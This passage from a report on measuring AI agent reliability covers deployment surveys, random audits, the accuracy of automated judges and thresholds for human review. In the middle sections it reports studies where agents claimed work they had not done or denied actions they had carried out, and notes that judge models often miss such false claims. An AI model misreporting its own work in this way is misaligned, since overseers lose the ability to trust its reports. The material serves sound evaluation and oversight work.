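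Consistent with this explanation, 77% of the technical leaders reported a rollback, compared with 69% of the business leaders, perhaps because technical staff are closer to the systems. Sinch presents this as a difference within the same organisations, but its description of the method mentions individual respondents, not matched pairs, so the two groups may have worked for different companies.

Companies with mature guardrails may also just use more agents. Suppose each agent independently has a 36% chance of being rolled back. A company with three agents then has a 74% chance of at least one rollback, and a company with four has an 83% chance, even if both monitor their agents equally well. Sinch's data make this plausible. In EMEA, the companies with the most mature governance were also the furthest along in deployment. In financial services, each step up in guardrail maturity made an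 organisation twice as likely to be at the most advanced level.

Rollbacks could also have led to better guardrails, because a company that has just leaked customers' data has a strong reason to improve them. The survey asked whether a rollback had ever happened but rated the guardrails as they were in early 2026, so its results don't show which came first. Strict guardrails may also include a rule for when to stop an agent. A company with such a rule would pause an agent for an error that another company noticed but tolerated.

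Greg Carlucci, an analyst at the advisory firm Gartner, told Customer Experience Dive that he sees a high rollback rate as almost a positive, because companies find some problems only once customers use the agent. His view is reasonable if the companies then repair the agent and bring it back, but the survey results don't show how often they did. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask each company how many agents it had run and for how long, who first noticed the failure, and when it built its guardrails.

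Morris also concludes from the same 81% that governance isn't the fix, because otherwise the most mature teams would roll back less. This is hard to reconcile with his first explanation, because if a higher rate reflects better detection, it can't also be evidence that guardrails don't work.

Sinch, which sells communications infrastructure, concludes that companies need better infrastructure. It calls satisfaction with infrastructure the strongest predictor of successful deployment. It bases this on a correlation of 0.52 between satisfaction with infrastructure and *confidence* in deployment, the strongest among the 4,656 pairs of variables it examined. But Sinch also reports that confidence had no connection with rollbacks. Of the respondents who were somewhat or very confident that their organisation was ready to deploy agents at scale, 75% had experienced a rollback, against 74% overall.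 Companies that are satisfied with their infrastructure and feel ready may therefore have had no fewer rollbacks than others.

This is managers' confidence, not agents', and it may be justified. The managers were asked about current readiness, after the rollbacks had happened, and a company that had found and fixed a fault might be right to feel ready.

### A sudden fall in trust

VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, has surveyed companies about a related decision, whether a person must approve an agent's work before it takes effect. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 56% of respondents whose organisations deployed autonomous agents either let some changes to live systems go ahead on automated checks alone or were working to allow this within a year, compared with 75% in July.

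Most of these organisations had given agents little control. In August, 32% allowed changes without human review, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes. Another 24% were working towards allowing this, and 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future. That last figure was up from 20% in July.

The August survey had 140 respondents, 16% of whom worked for organisations without autonomous agents. The 56% is therefore based on about 118 people, which gives a margin of error of about 9 points either way even for a random sample. These weren't random samples, because respondents to both surveys were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. The two surveys also drew on separate groups, so the fall doesn't show that any company changed its mind.

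Plumb considers whether a different mix of respondents could explain the change. People with the final say on buying AI made up 44% of the sample in July and 53% in August. This should have raised the figure, because these buyers were more willing than others to do without human review. If buyers and others had each answered as they did in July, August's mix would have produced a total of roughly 77%. Among buyers, the figure fell from 88% to 61%.

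The respondents may still have differed in ways that Plumb didn't compare. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between the two surveys. More than a quarter of these organisations are unlikely to have adopted the same product within a month, so the August group probably contained more OpenAI customers to begin with. Spending plans hardly changed, with about three in ten respondents in both months expecting human review to grow more than any other kind of spending on reliability. Some companies may well have become more cautious, but a fall of 19 points in one month needs confirmation from a survey that asks the same people twice.

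A result from August is more directly relevant to accuracy. Of the respondents whose organisations tested AI before release, 61% knew of at least one agent or other AI feature that had passed internal tests and then caused a failure for customers within the past year. Passing a company's own tests therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will work, as Cuadron and Gupta also found with coding agents. But the figure doesn't measure the share of releases that failed, because a company that had trouble with one release out of fifty counts the same as a company whose only release went wrong. The failures could also be outages or privacy breaches, and Plumb doesn't report how many led to a pause.

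### The 95% and the 40%

People often cite two other figures as evidence that agents are too inaccurate for business. The first is from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by MIT's NANDA project. Journalists summarised it as finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots fail. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, went through the report and found that this summary misstates both what the report counted and how it defined failure.

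According to Wiblin, 60% of the organisations had looked into AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into use successfully. The other 95% therefore includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, about a quarter succeeded.

A tool counted as a success only if it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months, so a perfectly accurate tool that broke even would have counted as a failure. Respondents named organisations' unwillingness to adopt new tools as the main obstacle. The report's failure rate, even if correct, is therefore not an error rate. The report also covers generative AI tools in general, not just agents.

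Wiblin also points out that the 5% seems to be based on 52 interviews, which would mean two or three successful companies. Three successes in 52 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 16%. Wiblin's alternative success rate has the same problem. If 20% of the 52 companies ran pilots, about ten did, and three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. His correction shows that the headline was wrong, but the report has too little data to provide a reliable replacement.

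All four people who wrote the report were working on agent technology and recommended agent frameworks, including their own project, as the solution to the failures they described. According to Wiblin, the report did not disclose this conflict of interest. The tools also ran on models from 2024, so the result would be out of date even with a larger sample.

The second figure is Gartner's 2025 forecast that companies will cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. Nobody can check it until then, and it isn't clear what counts as cancelling a project. A company that drops an idea after a few weeks of planning and one that withdraws an agent from thousands of customers might both count, although only the second has learned much about the agent's accuracy.

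The reasons also vary with who repeats the forecast. An article from Loyola University Chicago lists rising computing costs, a lack of standard protocols, and impressive prototypes that fail in real businesses. In ITPro's *The AI rollback nobody wants to talk about* (2026), Gartner analyst Anushree Verma blames pilot failures on "unclear business value, escalating cost, and inadequate risk controls." Neither list mentions accuracy. Inaccuracy may still contribute, because the staff time spent finding and correcting an agent's errors adds to its cost and reduces its value.

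Oreskovic (2026) reports in *Getting past the pilot* that executives who spoke at a conference in June 2026 also mostly blamed poor planning, scattered data and undocumented workflows rather than accuracy. One of them worked for Salesforce, which sells agents and so has an interest in blaming something other than the agents. But an agent that has no access to the right data or the company's procedures will also give wrong answers, so a "data problem" and an "accuracy problem" may be the same failure.

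People may repeat a forecast like Gartner's as if it were a finding. Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* says Gartner "forecast" that companies would abandon half of all generative AI projects after a first trial, but *Pilot purgatory is over* (2026), a chapter of the same report, says Gartner "has found" that they abandon at least half.

### How often accuracy stops a deployment

In these surveys, only Sinch asked companies why they had stopped a particular agent. The 22% that gave hallucination or brand risk as the reason are about 14% of all the organisations surveyed. This is the best available estimate, though a rough one, of the share of large companies that have stopped a customer-facing agent at least once because of what it said.

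The share of companies that had such a rollback, 22%, can't be converted into a rate for deployments without knowing how many agents each company had run. If every company had run only one, the rate would be 22%. If each had run five, and every agent had the same independent risk, the rate would be about 5% per agent. The average deployment in the survey covered 3.3 channels, such as email and web chat, but this doesn't show how many agents a company ran, because it may use one agent for several channels or several agents for one.

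The surveys also can't be used to link rollbacks to miscalibration, because none of them reports the error rate at which a company stopped its agent or whether the agent sounded less certain when it was wrong. Sinch describes a hallucination as an agent being "confidently wrong", but its respondents only ticked a category, so the data can't show how many rollbacks companies could have avoided by sending doubtful cases to staff.

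Companies have kept expanding their use of agents despite rollbacks. In Sinch's survey, 98% planned to spend more on AI in customer communications in 2026. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. A company can expand its use of agents before it knows how often they fail, so wider use isn't evidence that they work well.

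Many organisations seem to deal with unreliable agents by restricting them. Melissa Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed 306 practitioners and studied 20 deployments in depth. They found that 68% of production agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and that 74% of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work. Practitioners said reliability was their greatest difficulty. Such limits make sense because small errors add up quickly over many steps. The limits may also let organisations keep using inaccurate agents that they would otherwise have to withdraw. But the study covered agents that people were still building or using, so it can't show how many others were abandoned for making too many mistakes.

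## How reliability is measured once an agent is in use

An organisation has to measure its agent's reliability on the organisation's own work, and keep measuring after release. Benchmarks and surveys can't establish how reliable that particular agent is, and VentureBeat's August survey suggests that passing tests before release doesn't either.

### From pilot to live service

Someone has to write down what counts as success before an agent's reliability can be measured. In their review of reliability engineering, Pan and colleagues say a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions it applies to, and evidence gathered under those conditions. They count unacceptable conduct as failure even if the result is right, so an agent that pays the correct refund after opening another customer's record has failed. An agent that notices it lacks information and hands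 the task to a person has behaved reliably.

For an airline's refund agent, success might mean that the right amount reaches the right card, that the agent checked eligibility first, and that its closing message matches the database. These messages can be wrong. Advani found agents that reported work they hadn't done. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), which tested agents on banking tasks, found such claims in only 0.1% of episodes using a rule-based check, but agents often denied actions they had carried out.

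An organisation can compare an agent with its staff by running it in shadow mode, where staff handle each request as usual and the agent only records what it would have done. The agent's mistakes harm nobody, but the comparison works only until the agent and the employee act differently. If the employee looks up a booking number that the agent would have asked the customer for, the customer's next message responds to the employee, and nobody can tell how the agent's conversation would have continued. The employee may also be wrong, as the Canada Revenue Agency's staff often were, so someone has to grade the disagreements.

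In a staged release, the agent does some of the work, under limits that the owner loosens as evidence accumulates. Pan and colleagues recommend starting with tasks where a person confirms the result, such as extracting information from work orders. They would require human approval for irreversible actions until the controls have been shown to work in live use. An airline might begin with refunds that staff approve, then allow small refunds without approval, and later larger ones. At each stage the agent should get a random share of the requests it is meant to handle, because if staff give it only the easy ones, its success rate will probably fall when it gets the rest.

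### Why audits need a random sample

In an audit, people grade a sample of finished runs. Errors are more common in runs with low confidence, but checking only those runs misses the errors made with high confidence. Agent B from the first section, for example, succeeded on 35 of the 50 tasks it marked 90% and on 5 of the 50 it marked 10%. An owner who checked only the tasks marked 10% would find 45 errors, miss 15, and not learn that the agent succeeded on only 70% of the tasks it marked 90%.

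A random sample includes confident errors in proportion to how often they occur. If auditors find that 90% of 200 randomly chosen runs are correct, the margin of error is

1.96 · √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) = 0.042

or about 4 percentage points either way. Halving it takes four times as many audits. To support a claim that fewer than 1% of runs fail, auditors need about 300 runs without a single failure. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. With one failure in the sample, they would need about 475 runs.

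Auditors can check doubtful runs more often and still estimate the overall error rate, as long as every run has a known chance of selection above zero. Suppose an agent completes 800 runs with high confidence and 200 with low confidence. Auditors grade a random 10% of the first group and half of the second, and find 8 errors among 80 runs and 40 among 100. Dividing each group's errors by its chance of selection gives an estimated total of 8/0.1 + 40/0.5 = 160 errors, or 16% of all runs. Dividing the 48 errors by the 180 audited runs would give 27%, because low-confidence runs are overrepresented in the audit.

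The best way to divide audits among runs depends on how uncertain each run's result is. In simulations from *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026), auditing every run with the same probability gave an estimate of the success rate with a variance only about 8% higher than the ideal allocation did. A plain random sample is almost as good for that purpose, at least in that setting. Extra checks on doubtful runs are useful mainly because they catch more errors before customers do.

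Looking at the results too often can also mislead. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 runs each and recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every run. The interval contained the true success rate every time in only 53.5% of the audits. An owner who stops a pilot as soon as the interval looks good enough can therefore easily be misled by a run of chance successes. Deciding in advance how many runs to audit avoids this. Ameur and colleagues also tested an interval designed for continuous monitoring, which contained the true rate every time in 99.5% of the audits but was wider on average.

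The margins above also assume that runs are independent. Two hundred requests from ten customers provide less information than the same number from 200 customers, because each customer's requests are likely to be similar. In another simulation, Ameur and colleagues compared eight equally good agents on 40 software projects with ten tasks each. Treating all tasks as independent produced a false difference between agents 18.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% when tasks were grouped by project.

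### How accurate automated judges are

People grade slowly, so many organisations use a second model as a judge. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve such judges on 1,302 web-agent runs that experts had labelled. When the most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, passed a run, it was right only 69.8% of the time. The benchmarks' own fixed rules were right 83.8% of the time when they passed a run, but they recognised only 55.9% of the successful runs. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) found that a model judge based on o4-mini also rejected a lot of good work, though it rarely passed bad work.

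Newer LLM judges did better at grading phone agents. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six judging methods on 931 human-labeled runs, using five models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. A simple method that showed the judge a sample of screenshots often did as well as more elaborate methods. Pairs of human graders agreed on 88.4% of the runs before discussing their differences. If their errors were independent, each grader was wrong about 6% of the time, so the best judge, which was wrong about 9% of the time, was slightly less accurate than one person.

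Judge models are much worse at distinguishing false reports of success from true ones. Advani tested five judge models on tau2-bench runs, and none achieved an AUROC above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to treat a long, complex series of actions as evidence that the agent had completed the task. Advani's comparison left out the failures that agents admitted, which are presumably the easiest to recognise, so it doesn't contradict the results on phone agents.

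A judge's reliability also depends on its instructions and the information it receives. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, copied correct runs from a simulated support desk and inserted one fault into each copy, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. A small open-weight model that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 33% of the correct runs. When a fault left the reply unchanged, the model gave the faulty run the same verdict as the original. It therefore detected none of these faults, even though it flagged 34% to 76% of the runs containing them, depending on the type of fault. An evaluation without the correct originals would have counted those flags as detections.

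The same model did far better when it saw every step and had to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of 100 correct runs. But it was poor at checking the reply itself. Mohammadi had inserted four invented promises, and the model always caught one of them but caught the other three in only one of 42 runs. A hundred correct runs are also too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. At that rate, nearly half of the alarms could be false if 5% of live runs were faulty.

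A judge that notices errors helps only if someone acts on its findings. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) used generated conversations to test their company's agent for food and drink orders. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in a batch of 100 conversations, but the automatic release check failed none of the conversations. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but these notes did not affect the release check, which responded only to technical failures and a few fixed rules. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about faulty confirmations or shopping carts under "brand voice".

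### Correcting for a judge's errors

An organisation that knows a judge's error rates can correct the success rate it reports. Suppose a judge passes 95% of good work and 40% of bad work, and the agent's true success rate is 70%. The judge will report

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 78.5%

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, reverse this calculation with a formula from 1978. Sensitivity is the share of good work that the judge passes, here 0.95, and specificity is the share of bad work that it rejects, here 0.60:

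true success rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives 0.385 / 0.55 = 70%. Without the correction, the judge overstates any success rate below about 89% and understates any above it. It also makes improvements look smaller, so a rise in the agent's success rate from 70% to 90% would be reported as a rise from 78.5% to 89.5%. If a judge passes everything, as the release check for the ordering agent did, the denominator is zero and no correction is possible.

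Measuring the judge's error rates requires human labels, which raises the question of whether the judge is needed. The table shows the margin of error from 200 human labels, for the same judge and a true success rate of 70%. The second and third rows assume the judge has also graded a very large number of runs.

| Use of the 200 labels | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Take the success rate in a random sample and ignore the judge | 6.4 points |
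| Measure the judge's error rates on 100 good and 100 bad runs, then use the formula | 7.5 points |
| Regrade a random sample and subtract the judge's average error | 5.3 points |

For the method in the third row, people regrade 200 randomly chosen runs. If the judge passed 78.5% of them and the people pass 70%, the owner subtracts 8.5 points from the judge's success rate for all runs. In this example, the formula does worse than using no judge, because dividing by 0.55 magnifies every error in its inputs. The formula is more useful with a better judge, or if the owner can reuse the same error rates for other agents and later months.

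Reusing them is risky, however, because a judge's error rates depend on the work it is judging. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of the runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Lee and colleagues show that their correction remains valid when the mix of data changes, but only if the judge's two error rates stay the same.

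Suppose a second agent also succeeds 70% of the time, but its runs are longer and the judge passes only 80% of its good work. The judge will report 68%, close to the true rate, but the formula will lower this to 51%. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that the formula was off by up to 24.5 points on average and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Correcting the judge's scores with random human audits of each agent's own runs kept the average error below 0.3 points. They recommend random audits as the default for anyone with a budget for human graders.

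For comparisons between models, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting how much the judge's accuracy differs from one model to the other. If the difference is large, using the same correction for both isn't defensible. When two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can make the worse one look better.

### When to send a task to a person

An owner who uses selective execution has to choose a confidence threshold for accepting work without review. The right threshold depends on costs. Suppose an error that gets through costs L, a review costs c, and reviewers find and fix every error. If a task has a probability p of being right, accepting it without review has an expected cost of (1 − p) · L. This is cheaper than a review only if

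(1 − p) · L < c, which is true exactly when p > 1 − c / L

If an error costs $200 and a review costs $5, the threshold is 97.5%. A task with a 90% chance of success has an expected error cost of $20, so a $5 review is worthwhile. The threshold should depend on what the agent is about to do, because the cost of an error does. Sending an email that could reach the wrong customer may call for a much higher threshold than issuing a small refund.

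The rule fails for an overconfident agent when the threshold lies between its stated confidence and its actual success rate. Suppose an error costs only $25, so the threshold is 80%, and the owner accepts 1,000 tasks that Agent B marked 90%. The owner expects the errors to cost $2,500, but only 70% of the tasks succeed, so the errors cost $7,500. Reviewing every task would have cost $5,000. If an error cost $200, the threshold would be 97.5%, and the owner would review the tasks whether the success rate was 70% or 90%.

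A random audit can show that tasks an agent marks 90% succeed only 70% of the time, but high thresholds are difficult to verify. To show that tasks marked 98% succeed more than 97.5% of the time, auditors would need to check about 120 of them and find no errors. The rule also saves little if the agent's confidence barely distinguishes good work from bad. If every task has about a 90% chance of success regardless of the agent's stated confidence, the owner should review all of them when errors cost $200 and none when they cost $25. Other information may then help. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, the number of steps sometimes ranked runs better than stated confidence did.

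### Failure rates, severity and recovery

A count of failures means little without the amount of work done, which reliability engineers call exposure. For agents, this could be the number of tool calls or hours of work. Pan and colleagues know of no public record of both failures and exposure for agents, so they use self-driving cars as an example. Companies that test these cars in California report each time a car leaves autonomous mode, along with the miles driven. The table covers December 2017 to November 2019.

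| Company | Events | Events per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |

Waymo had the most events but the lowest rate, about a seventh of Zoox's. Failures tend to cluster in time, which makes trends less certain than they look. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%. Waymo's seemed to fall by 2%, but once Pan and colleagues allowed for clustering, the drop could have been due to chance. These events aren't crashes, and a low rate could also mean that a car stayed in autonomous mode when it shouldn't have.

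Pan and colleagues note that most agent failures are harmless but some are catastrophic, and they estimate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. Suppose 10% of an agent's tasks contain an error that costs $200, and one task in 1,000 causes a loss of $50,000. Averaged over all tasks, the ordinary errors cost $20 per task and the rare ones cost $50. Yet an audit of 200 tasks has an 82% chance of including none of the rare errors, and auditors would need to check about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

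Because random samples miss such events, engineers try to provoke them before release. They can give the agent broken tools, corrupted memory or web pages with hidden instructions, and check whether the safeguards detect and contain the resulting errors. Pan and colleagues also recommend a separate program, which the agent can't switch off, to check each action against the agent's permissions before it takes effect. This protection doesn't depend on the agent's confidence.

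How much harm an error does depends on how quickly people notice and reverse it. Pan and colleagues therefore include among their measures the time to detect a failure, the time to recover from it and how often rollbacks succeed. An agent that often issues wrong refunds may do little damage if staff can cancel them the same day, while a rarer error that nobody notices for months may affect thousands of customers.

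### Measurements from live use

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains one of the few published measurements of agents doing real work. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required the researcher who set them to intervene at least once. Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths.

If all these interventions were necessary, fewer than half of the successes would have happened without a person. But some may have been unnecessary, or may have reflected a change of plan rather than a mistake by the agent, so the figure isn't an error rate. It does show that the success rate of an agent and a researcher working together can't be taken as the success rate of the agent alone. It doesn't show whether the agents warned that they needed help.

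An automated judge graded these tasks, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes. If those tasks failed more often than the rest, leaving them out made the success rates too high. OpenAI published no error rates for the judge in that post, so readers can't correct for its mistakes. The users were OpenAI's own researchers, who are probably better than most people at noticing when an agent needs help.

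Tang and colleagues' study of coding sessions has the opposite gap, because it counted only problems that developers noticed. Neither source reports how many failures occurred per tool call or hour of work. Pan and colleagues consider the lack of such records a greater obstacle than the lack of statistical methods, since the methods used for cars would also work for agents.

### Testing again after a change

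Test results may no longer hold after an update, so Pan and colleagues recommend documenting each change and treating it as a repair, with the owner comparing the failure rate before and after. Changes to the program around the model can also affect results, even if the model stays the same. In *The Harness Is the Model*, such changes altered how well agents followed banking conduct rules. The effect differed between models, so the results of retesting with one model may not hold for another.

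Small declines in reliability take many audited runs to detect. With 200 runs before a change and 200 after, an owner has about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80%. To have the same chance of detecting a fall to 85%, the owner needs about 680 runs before and 680 after. Repeating a fixed set of test tasks usually requires fewer runs, because the tasks are equally difficult both times.

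A fixed test set can't reveal drift, the gradual change in what customers ask or in the data the agent uses. Owners can watch for drift with measures that need no grading, such as how often the agent hands over a task, how often staff override it, and how many tool calls return errors. A sudden change in one of these is a good reason to audit more runs, though it doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen.

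### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published guidance on testing AI, but appears to let each organisation set its own acceptable error rate. Its 2023 risk management framework covers responsibilities, measurement and the response to problems. According to Pan and colleagues, a 2026 draft adds a four-stage method: set objectives, build tests for the particular use, measure, and examine the evidence. They consider NIST's frameworks useful for organising the work, but say a reliability claim still needs measured results for the exact system in use.

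Guidance on monitoring after release is less developed. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, lists gaps and open questions instead of setting tests. NIST drew the findings from three workshops with practitioners and a literature review. Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on monitoring methods, which suggests that many had no accepted procedure to follow.

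### Missing outcomes and human error

Auditors often can't tell whether a run succeeded. A customer may dispute a refund weeks later, and a tax office may reject an agent's advice only after a year. Suppose auditors examine 1,000 runs and find 810 right, 90 wrong and 100 unclear. Leaving out the unclear runs gives a success rate of 90%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 81% to 91%. Reporting the range is more honest, and the agent's owner can narrow it by rechecking the unclear runs once their results are known.

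Human graders also make mistakes, which matters most for very reliable agents. If graders are wrong 6% of the time, as the agreement rate for phone agents suggests, an agent that fails on 1% of its tasks will appear to fail on about 7%. A second grader can recheck the apparent failures and remove most of the false ones, but won't find real failures that the first grader passed. Claims of very low failure rates therefore need either unusually careful graders or results that a program can check.

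Reviewers may also pay less attention when errors are rare. With an agent that is right 97% of the time, they see about 32 good results for every bad one. Pan and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, among the conditions that can let failures through. If an agent has a 90% chance of completing a task correctly, a missed error costs $200, and a $5 review catches only half of the errors, the expected loss is $10. The total expected cost is then $15, compared with the $5 an owner would expect if they assumed perfect review.

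An owner can measure what share of faults reviewers catch by adapting Mohammadi's method and inserting known faults into correct runs before review. If the reviewers catch 30 of 50, their detection rate is about 60%, give or take 14 points. Inserted faults may be easier or harder to spot than the agent's own, so the owner should base them on errors from earlier audits. The owner should also stop each altered run before it reaches a customer.
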